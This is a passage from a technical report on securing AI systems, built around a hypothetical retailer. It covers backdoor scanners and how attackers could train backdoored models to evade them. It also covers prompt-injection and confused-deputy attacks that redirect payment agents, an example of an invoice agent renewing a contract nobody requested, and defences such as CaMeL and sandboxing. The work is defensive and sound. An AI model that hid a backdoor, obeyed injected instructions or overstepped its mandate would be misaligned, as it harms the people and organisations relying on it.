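The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

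These results mostly concern fixed trigger phrases, and the final step used measures designed for the two behaviours in the test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead examines a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from that model was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that relied on such samples would have had very little evidence of it.

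Other scanners look for unusual patterns in the weights, and they can flag legitimate training as tampering. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with smaller adjustments than the others, and correcting for this removed the false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all three backdoored models correctly, but it also labelled all five clean ones suspicious. Such errors would matter to the retailer, which changes its model's weights every month.

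#### Watching internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes' training data did not include the trigger.

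*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes detecting a backdoor's activation from finding its trigger. A probe that detects activation can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger. The same limit applies to the method in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which compares a running model's answers with a safe baseline and had 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms.

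A team can't count on reproducing any of these figures in its own system. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 published defences against various machine learning risks and brought 11 of them into a common testing framework.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the retailer wants to use a downloaded model and scans it first. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

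*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *p* is the placeholder 2%, and *d* and *f* come from the Microsoft scanner's results for fixed outputs, then *d* is 36/41, or 88%, and *f* is zero. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have a backdoor. The scanner catches about 176 of them and misses 24. It also passes all 9,800 clean models, so a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.25%, or one in 400.

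Both rates are uncertain. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in eighteen. The detection rate also depends on which backdoors attackers use. The next table shows how much these rates matter.

| Assumption | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
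| Same rates as in the test | 88% | 0% | 0.25% | 100% |
| More false alarms | 88% | 20% | 0.31% | 8% |
| More false alarms, and half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner always misses | 44% | 20% | 1.4% | 4% |
| Undetectable backdoors | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

False alarms make an alarm much weaker evidence of a backdoor, but they barely affect the evidence from a clean scan. A clean scan is much weaker evidence if the scanner misses whole classes of backdoor. The last row applies the definition from Goldwasser and colleagues. If alarms are equally common on clean and backdoored models, the scan doesn't change the probability that a model is backdoored.

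A capable attacker can also lower the detection rate. Microsoft has published its method, so someone planning to release a backdoored model could build a similar scanner and keep changing the model until it passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would make it harder to find.

Hiding a backdoor makes training harder and can make the backdoor fail. Hughes and colleagues tried training backdoored models so that their internal activity on normal inputs stayed close to that of a clean model, which took roughly twice the computing power. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs that ruined the model, but those meant to stop it refusing harmful requests mostly failed.

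### Decisions a clean result can support

A clean scan is useful when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. It can help the retailer choose between two models that are otherwise equally suitable, or decide that a model is ready for a trial without customer data. An alarm can justify a delay even if it is probably false, because trying another model takes little effort. The tester can also check whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour, which gives much stronger evidence than the alarm alone.

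A clean scan is a poor reason to give the model more access. On the retailer's map, a compromised model could cause a loss of £170,000. If the probability of compromise is 2%, the expected loss is £3,400. A clean scan reduces that to about £420 if the scanner works as well as it did in the test, or to about £2,400 under the assumptions in the table's third row. But if the model does have a backdoor, the loss is still £170,000, because the scan doesn't change what the model can reach.

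Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. If the retailer later lets the assistant issue refunds, it should keep the rule that rejects any refund larger than the order, however many scans the model has passed.

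## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

A model that passes every scan can still do harm if text from a stranger manipulates it. Designers therefore also need controls that work after the model has been manipulated, whether by a hidden trigger or an ordinary email. Most of these controls are conventional software that sits between the model and its tools. They all block some useful work, and they help little when the decision is a matter of judgement.

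### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A prompt injection can come from the person using the model, but it is harder to deal with when it is in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that swindlers use on people. A filter has little to detect in a message that looks like a normal request for payment. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published filters. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, cites a test in which human attackers got past all 12 defences. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, like David C of the NCSC, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix.

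The harm a manipulated model can do depends on its authority. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority induces it to use its own authority on their behalf. In guidance on agentic AI written with allied agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then sends carefully worded requests that lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent acts under its own valid identity.

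An identity check alone can't catch this, just as it couldn't catch the support assistant's improper refund. The system has to consider what led the agent to make the request, or limit what any request can do.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose the retailer sets up a second assistant for its accounts office, and a bookkeeper tells it to pay this month's invoice from a supplier called Marsh Packaging. The assistant can search the mailbox, read emails, send money and look up approved suppliers in a register, which lists each supplier's bank account and open orders. Marsh has one open order, for £1,200. The retailer trusts the bookkeeper and the register but not the mailbox, because anyone can send email to it.

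An assistant that believes the wrong email might try to make any of these payments:

- an extra payment of £9,000 to a stranger;
- a redirected payment, in which Marsh's £1,200 goes to somebody else's account;
- an inflated payment of £1,900 to Marsh;
- payment of a false invoice, which has the right account and amount but is for boxes that never arrived.

### Fixed rules outside the model

The simplest control is a few lines of code that reject any payment above a limit, say £1,500. This stops the £9,000 payment and the inflated one, regardless of what the model has read. The redirected payment still gets through because its amount is correct, and an attacker who guesses the limit can ask for an extra £1,400 instead of £9,000. The retailer's staff also have to pay a genuine £3,500 invoice by hand.

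OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce the threshold. If the threshold were in the assistant's own code, an attacker who controlled the build server could remove it.

The same guide describes a failure that can happen without an attacker. An invoice agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Limits on payment size don't prevent this, so the retailer would also need a rule about purpose, such as accepting only payments against an existing order.

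### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs meant to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action.

The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates the bookkeeper's request into one of a few preset actions, such as paying the next invoice recorded for a supplier. It never sees what the action returns, so no email can influence it. But somebody has to enter the invoices in the register first, which is the work the retailer wanted the assistant to do.

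In plan-then-execute, the model may see results, but it fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. For Marsh, the plan might be to find the invoice, read it and make one payment. The email can't add a second payment of any size, but it can still change the amount and account number of the planned one, because the assistant reads both from it. The bookkeeper also can't tell the assistant to deal with whatever suppliers have asked for today, because the right actions would depend on the emails.

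Another design, called map-reduce, suits large batches of emails. A separate copy of the model reads each email and may return only a restricted answer, such as a number or a yes or no. A later step combines the answers. If the bookkeeper wants to know how much the retailer owes, a malicious email can misstate its own invoice but can't affect how the others are read.

Willison (2023) introduced the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. It stores its answer under a name such as "amount due", which the privileged model can pass to the payment tool without seeing the value. Ordinary software fills in the value when it calls the tool. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program.

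The last of the six, context minimisation, deals with dishonest users. For example, when a customer asks a chatbot for a quote, the system turns the question into a database query and deletes the customer's words, including any attempt to talk the model into a discount, before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their designs are safer because they give up some generality. They expect this loss to be small for an email and calendar assistant, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes.

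### Tracking where each value came from

Separating the two models doesn't stop the redirected payment. The plan contains one payment, as it should, but the quarantined model reads the account number from an email that an attacker may have written. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the retailer, the privileged model might write a program like this:

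```
email   = latest_email(from_supplier="Marsh Packaging")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the bank account", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

CaMeL would then handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program after seeing only the bookkeeper's request and descriptions of the tools.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each line. It records that the contents of `email` came from an untrusted source.
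3. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number in a fixed format. The interpreter marks both as untrusted too, because they derive from the email.
4. Before calling `pay`, the interpreter checks the retailer's policy. Suppose this allows an amount from an email if it doesn't exceed the open order, but requires the account number to come from the register.
5. This account number came from the email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the bookkeeper to approve it.

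The check works even if the email has completely fooled the quarantined model. It also blocks a legitimate first payment to a new supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice, and a payment to an existing supplier who really has changed banks.

For bank accounts alone, a list of approved account numbers would work nearly as well and be simpler. Tracking is more useful when no fixed list would work, such as when the assistant sends documents and the permitted recipients depend on each document's contents.

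Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced, handles that case by recording who may read each piece of data as well as whether it is trustworthy. When the assistant combines two sources, only people who could read both may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are

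{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own. The rule prevents an accidental leak as well as a malicious one.

These systems are only as good as their policies, which somebody has to write and update. Willison was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do this. The retailer's engineers would do it instead, but they would have to revisit the policy whenever they added a tool.

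### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

*AgentDojo* is a standard test of prompt injection, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in areas such as banking, travel and office work. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks in *AgentDojo* while completing a comparable number of tasks.

Later tests with several agents found that CaMeL caused a larger drop in completed tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, with another agent directing them, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran it. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4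 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent discovered that it needed another step when the program could no longer be changed. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' more optimistic view may still be right for email, where a task such as paying a known supplier rarely involves choosing the next step from the last result, the way diagnosing a machine often does.

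The models also differed more than the averages show. CaMeL cut the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time. For these two models, the measured benefit was small compared with the loss in completed tasks. But an attacker can send many emails. If each had an independent 1.5% chance of success, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeded. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. The loss in completed tasks is therefore easier to justify for an assistant that can send money than for one that only drafts replies.

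Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on values, so their tests cover the fixed program but not the check on the account number. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether CaMeL prevents redirected payments. Adding policies would block some legitimate actions and might raise the cost further.

#### When one agent instructs another

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the fact that an agent treats whoever calls it as its user. If the directing agent copies text from an email into its instructions to a payment agent, the payment agent's privileged model treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with a source of untrusted data allows some requests in which that data can change the plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. Certifying each agent separately therefore doesn't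 establish that the whole system is safe.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it in the test, but the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The software also inherits a flaw from CaMeL. Its interpreter can fail to track an untrusted value's influence when the value only decides which branch of the program runs.

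### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test that a team can apply before choosing an architecture. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The retailer's payment assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails, can access the company's bank account and sends money.

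The retailer could remove one property in several ways. It could let the assistant read email only from approved suppliers, much as Meta suggests limiting it to trustworthy senders. But a designer who assumes breach must allow for an attacker controlling one supplier's mailbox, who could use that trusted address to request a redirected payment. The retailer could instead take away the assistant's access to the bank, so that it only prepares payments for someone else to make. Or it could have the bookkeeper approve every payment, but then the assistant could not pay invoices overnight.

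The table compares the main designs on the same example.

| Design | What it stops | What can get through | Useful task it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of £1,500 a payment | Extra £9,000 payment, inflated payment | Redirected payment, false invoice | Paying a genuine £3,500 invoice |
| Preset actions using only the register | Anything that depends on an email's text | False invoice that staff have recorded | Reading invoices from email |
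| Plan fixed before reading, or dual LLM | Extra payment of any size | Redirected and inflated payments, false invoice | Dealing with whatever suppliers ask for |
| CaMeL with the policy above | Extra, redirected and inflated payments | False invoice | Paying a new supplier from its first invoice |
| Approval of every payment | Whatever the bookkeeper notices | Whatever looks right | Paying invoices overnight |

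### Decisions that no rule can check

The false invoice gets past every automatic check in the table. If the warehouse recorded deliveries, a rule could compare the invoice with that record instead of relying on judgement. It is worth looking for such records before giving the decision to a model.

Some decisions can't be converted in this way. The retailer may want an assistant to judge whether a customer's account of a ruined wedding present deserves a goodwill payment, or whether a consultant's explanation for a higher fee is reasonable. Both decisions are about untrusted text, so the model has to read it. Denying the model tools or restricting its answer to yes or no doesn't help much, since the attacker only needs it to answer "yes".

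Designers then have to limit the cost of a wrong answer by capping both each payment and the daily total. Without the daily limit, 40 false claims at £1,500 each would cost £60,000 in a day. If the limit is *D* pounds a day and staff take *n* days to notice a fraud, the loss is at most *D* × *n* pounds. With a limit of £4,000 and a check every five days, that is £20,000. Checking every day reduces it to £4,000 without turning down any more genuine claims, provided the checker can recognise a false one.

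Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The assistant can schedule a payment for the next afternoon so that staff can cancel it, or archive an email instead of deleting it. Disclosure can't be reversed, because the recipient already has the information. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo its earlier reading of sensitive records or block other ways they could leak. If a leak would be serious, the designer has to limit what the agent can read.

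### The limits of human review

Human review is the usual last resort for these decisions, and it works best when the reviewer sees few requests and has enough information to judge them. Suppose the assistant makes 40 payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. A bookkeeper who reviews every payment will see a fraudulent one about every 50 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 good ones. If fixed rules can safely clear 36 of the 40, and all the fraudulent payments are among the other four, one in 200 of the payments the bookkeeper reviews will be fraudulent.

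Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers' warning about user fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything. He adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when tired from jet lag. Microsoft also argues that routine approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, though it gives no measurements. McKerchar recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones.

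Paying attention doesn't protect users if the approval request hides the important facts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users may not understand the technical commands they have to approve, that reviewing an email through a voice interface is much harder than on a screen, and that even a vigilant user can miss data concealed in a normal-looking message. A manipulated assistant that writes its own approval request can also describe the payment falsely, so ordinary software should build the approval screen from the actual payment and show the amount, the account and where the account number came from. McKerchar also wants each approval tied to one specific request, so that the agent can't imitate an approval or reuse an old one.

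Some products use a second model as the reviewer. In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model vets the agent's actions. According to 9to5Google, it receives only a description of each proposed action, without unfiltered web content. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer can still misjudge an action, and it may share weaknesses with the model it checks. OpenAI advises never relying on such advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

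### What the joint guidance asks for

In their 2026 guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

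For agents that organisations do deploy, designers should, under the guidance, set explicit control flows so that an agent can't plan actions outside its authorised objectives. One way to do this would be to fix the program in advance, as in CaMeL. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval where a mistake would do serious harm, for example before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before the deletion goes ahead.

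The guidance is less clear about work of moderate importance. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones, although an agent confined to low-risk tasks should rarely take either kind of action. Several agents that run on the same model might also accept the same false invoice. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the retailer's assistant would not pay invoices but only prepare payments for staff. The agencies accept that kind of loss, and want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

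### Whether widely used products have adopted these designs

McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The post is undated but cites a Google study from April 2026. Microsoft's releases have since made the claim too broad.

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. FIDES labels data, checks the labels before a tool runs and can send untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). It is coarser than CaMeL because once untrusted text enters the model's context, it normally treats the rest of the run as untrusted. An assistant that had read one supplier's email could therefore lose access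 to a protected payment tool until it restarted.

The more serious weakness is that the software treats data as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label its source. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default.

A later Microsoft post describes similar support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. Users have to turn on an experimental feature, which covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. So at least one widely used agent includes part of such a design as an option. Microsoft's releases do not apply to the other companies' products that McKerchar named.

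Other companies have adopted narrower protections. Besides the reviewing model in Chrome, Google limits the browser's agent to websites relevant to its task. OpenAI has a safeguard that keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web addresses it visits, but warns that the safeguard doesn't make the pages trustworthy. A deceptive page could still lead the agent to make a bad purchase.

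## Dividing access to credentials, networks and model weights

The rules around the retailer's payment assistant help only if an attacker has to go through the assistant. Someone who copies its payment key can send money without fooling a model. Designers therefore also divide up the infrastructure, so that an attacker who takes over one account or machine gains as little access as possible to the others. Most of this is ordinary systems administration, although agents, AI gateways and model weights each complicate it.

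### How an internal AI tool helped intruders at Binance

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's account. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advert and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malware.

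On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of these computers held a token, which is a stored credential, that let its holder deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

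The attackers apparently never stole the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the day after the theft, reports no evidence that any leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys because they could make the signing service use them. Locking a key away protects it from copying, but the designer also has to restrict who can request its use.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. The rest was familiar, including an overly broad deployment permission. Muncaster's report doesn't describe what the tool could do, so it is unclear whether the attackers gave instructions to a model or exploited a flaw in the software around it. Either way, a map of Binance's system needed an arrow from the AI tool to every computer it could affect.

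### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The first step is to give each service and agent its own identity. If the retailer's assistant, gateway and fine-tuning job share one account, staff can't tell from the logs which of them read a file, and they can't cut off one without stopping all three. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) recommends cryptographic identities for agents and separate permissions for each task. A component with a cryptographic identity proves it by signing a fresh challenge with a private key that it never sends, so an attacker who records the exchange can't reuse it.

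The second step is to replace permanent keys with temporary ones. The retailer's monthly fine-tuning could work like this:

1. The job proves its identity to a service that issues credentials.
2. The service checks that a run is due. It then issues a key that can read this month's checked tickets and write to one new folder.
3. The storage system checks the key on every request.
4. The key expires when the run ends, or after 12 hours if the run hangs.

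If an attacker copies a one-hour key at a random moment, the key has 30 minutes left on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key. Expiry helps less when the attacker still controls the machine, because they can use it to request another key. At Binance, the attackers had access to the wallet engineers' computers for up to nine days before the theft, so a one-hour key might only have made them wait for a new one. For a permission as powerful as deploying code next to a wallet, the service that issues keys should also require a person to do something malware can't, such as touching a physical security key.

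Agents that work for several people need a further rule. An internal tool with its own broad account can become a confused deputy. The usual remedy is to allow an action only if the agent, the user and the current task all permit it:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions.

Suppose a support tool can repair 200 staff computers, but a particular engineer is allowed to change only one of them. An intruder who uses the tool as that engineer can then change only that computer. Something outside the tool has to enforce this limit, because if the tool holds a master credential for all 200 computers and checks the limit in its own code, someone who takes over the tool can skip the check.

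The retailer can limit the access that any one credential-issuing service controls by using separate services for training and customer-facing systems, and by requiring two people to make any change to either service's rules.

### Zones for each stage of the work

A network zone is a group of machines that can reach each other more easily than they can reach anything else. Without zones, one intrusion can spread to many machines. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber et al., 2026) describes a 2021 breach at the security camera company Verkada, which lacked proper network controls and unique, complex passwords. The hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras, audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials.

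The retailer could divide its machine learning work into four zones, using a separate cloud account for each:

| Zone | Can read | Can write | Outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Closed tickets, outside datasets | Cleaned dataset | Downloads from listed sites |
| Training | Cleaned dataset, current weights | Candidate weights | None |
| Evaluation | Candidate weights, private test questions | Test results | None |
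| Serving | Approved weights, open tickets | Replies, closed tickets | Customers' messages and replies to them |

A separate release account copies candidate weights into the serving zone after they pass the tests, and no machine in the four zones can use that account. An attacker who breaks into the customer-facing machines can read open tickets and send false replies, but can't replace the stored weights. The test questions should also stay out of the training zone, because an attacker there could otherwise train a bad model to pass the tests.

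Zones don't stop harmful material that travels by an approved route. Closed tickets go from serving to data preparation by design, so a customer can still try to plant a training example. The retailer's map also keeps the arrow from the fine-tuning job to the model, since evaluation can miss a backdoor. The zones do give the retailer a small number of routes that it can check.

### Sandboxes for code that nobody has checked

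Machine learning teams run a lot of unfamiliar code, including downloaded example notebooks and programs just written by an agent. A sandbox limits what such code can access. Segal advises running any unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, and says this would remove the whole fake-interview attack. Locking down every developer's laptop would be harder, and Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who considers these laptops among the hardest devices to restrict without getting in the way of work.

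Segal's advice works only if the virtual machine contains nothing worth stealing and can't reach anything important. A virtual machine that holds a cloud key or has an open connection to the company's network would give an attacker a good starting point for further attacks.

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, propose a design that deals with both problems. It is for agents that test computer systems for security flaws, whose work exposes them to hostile systems. The agent's commands run in a worker, and the designers presume that an attacker will eventually control it. A separate orchestrator runs the agent's main loop and keeps the keys. The design follows a few principles:

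- The worker holds no secrets, and everything inside it counts as public. If a tool needs a key, the request goes through the orchestrator, so the worker never sees the key.
- The worker and orchestrator have separate operating environments and networks, and they share no folders. One channel carries commands and their output, and another carries files. The orchestrator treats whatever arrives through either as potentially malicious.
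- All the worker's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that sits outside the worker and refuses unapproved destinations. Only the user can change the list or approve a change that the model suggests.
- The few tools that need extra privileges run in workers of their own. The model can use them only through a narrow interface that leaves out any option for running arbitrary code.

Suppose the retailer wants an agent to write code that analyses why customers return goods. Its worker could receive a table of returns with the names removed, but no keys or internet access. An attacker who controlled the worker could falsify the analysis, but couldn't send the table to an outside server or use the worker to enter the ticket archive.

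Pasquini and colleagues identify two problems that their design doesn't fully solve. If the worker needs some internet access, an attacker can misuse whatever access the proxy allows. An agent may also save a malicious note in its memory and follow it in a later job. People can approve rare changes, such as a new skill, but an agent writes to memory too often for anyone to approve each entry. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest sharing as little memory as possible between jobs.

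### Why an AI gateway concentrates risk

This design takes secrets away from the worker but stores them in the orchestrator. An AI gateway has the same drawback. Staff can use it to cap spending or withdraw access in one place, but whoever controls it can use all the stored keys and read every prompt, as the retailer's map showed.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, offers a single interface to more than 100 model providers. The cloud security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on. In the Wiz report *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) explains that LiteLLM can also connect models to outside tools, run administrators' own code and forward requests to internal addresses, so an attacker may be able to move from the gateway into the surrounding cloud environment.

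Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6%, about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. If an operator hadn't set up authentication, the software treated every visitor as an administrator. LiteLLM has since changed that behaviour and patched the other flaws that Wiz reported as vulnerabilities, but operators still have to install the update.

The scan covered only gateways exposed to the internet, so the rate among gateways on private networks may differ from 9.6%. A private gateway with a default key is still a serious weakness, because anyone who gets onto the network can use it.

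The retailer can reduce what its gateway exposes. It can give each provider key a spending cap, allow administration only from a separate network, and keep tool credentials out of the gateway. It could also run separate gateways for customer support and accounts, so that someone who stole the support gateway's keys wouldn't get the accounts gateway's keys. Two gateways take more upkeep, and if they run the same version of LiteLLM, an attacker can use the same flaw on both.

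### Logs that a compromised component can't rewrite

The gateway is a convenient place to record prompts and responses, but an attacker who controls it could change records stored there. Each component should send its log entries straight to a store in another account, using a credential that can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

Each entry can also include a cryptographic hash of the previous one. The hash is a short value computed from the entry's text, and it changes if the text does. If somebody deletes entry 50, the hash in entry 51 no longer matches the entry before it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a different system.

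These measures protect log entries after the component has sent them. A compromised component can still send false entries or stop sending any, so an alarm should go off when entries stop arriving. Staff should also compare the entries with records from the other side of each transaction. If the payment assistant's log shows 40 payments and the bank's shows 41, staff should investigate the difference.

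The retailer can also keep less in the log store. If an investigator needs only the time, the account and the action, the retailer can delete the copies of customers' conversations sooner.

### Protecting model weights from theft

A company can't cancel a stolen copy of a model the way it can cancel a stolen key, and the thief can run the copy without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. Large models are also expensive to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

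A retailer that uses publicly available weights has no reason to keep them secret. But if it fine-tunes the model on customers' tickets, the new weights may contain traces of those tickets, so the retailer should guard those weights like other customer data.

#### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of protection against the theft of model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

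| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional attackers looking for easy targets | Few copies of the weights, all on monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits enforced in hardware, encryption during use, four independent layers |
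| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers |

These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether companies must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

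RAND's security levels cover only theft, not attacks on a model's integrity, so a company could meet SL4 and still train on poisoned data.

Reducing the number of copies of the model weights is a sensible first task, because securing one copy does not protect another on a laptop. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines.

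#### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can export weights, or take another sensitive action, alone. The process might work as follows:

1. A researcher asks to copy a named file to a named destination.
2. Ordinary software shows a second person the file, its size and the destination.
3. The second person approves from a separate device with their own security key.
4. The system checks that the two identities differ and issues a credential that works once, for that copy only.

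RAND introduces such approval at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. It also helps against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. In the Binance case, the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so they might have satisfied a rule that required only a click on each computer. Requiring approval on a separate device makes this harder, and an approver from another team may be less likely to fall for the same trick.

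The retailer must also apply the rule to anyone who can change it. Otherwise an administrator could turn the rule off, copy the weights and turn it back on.

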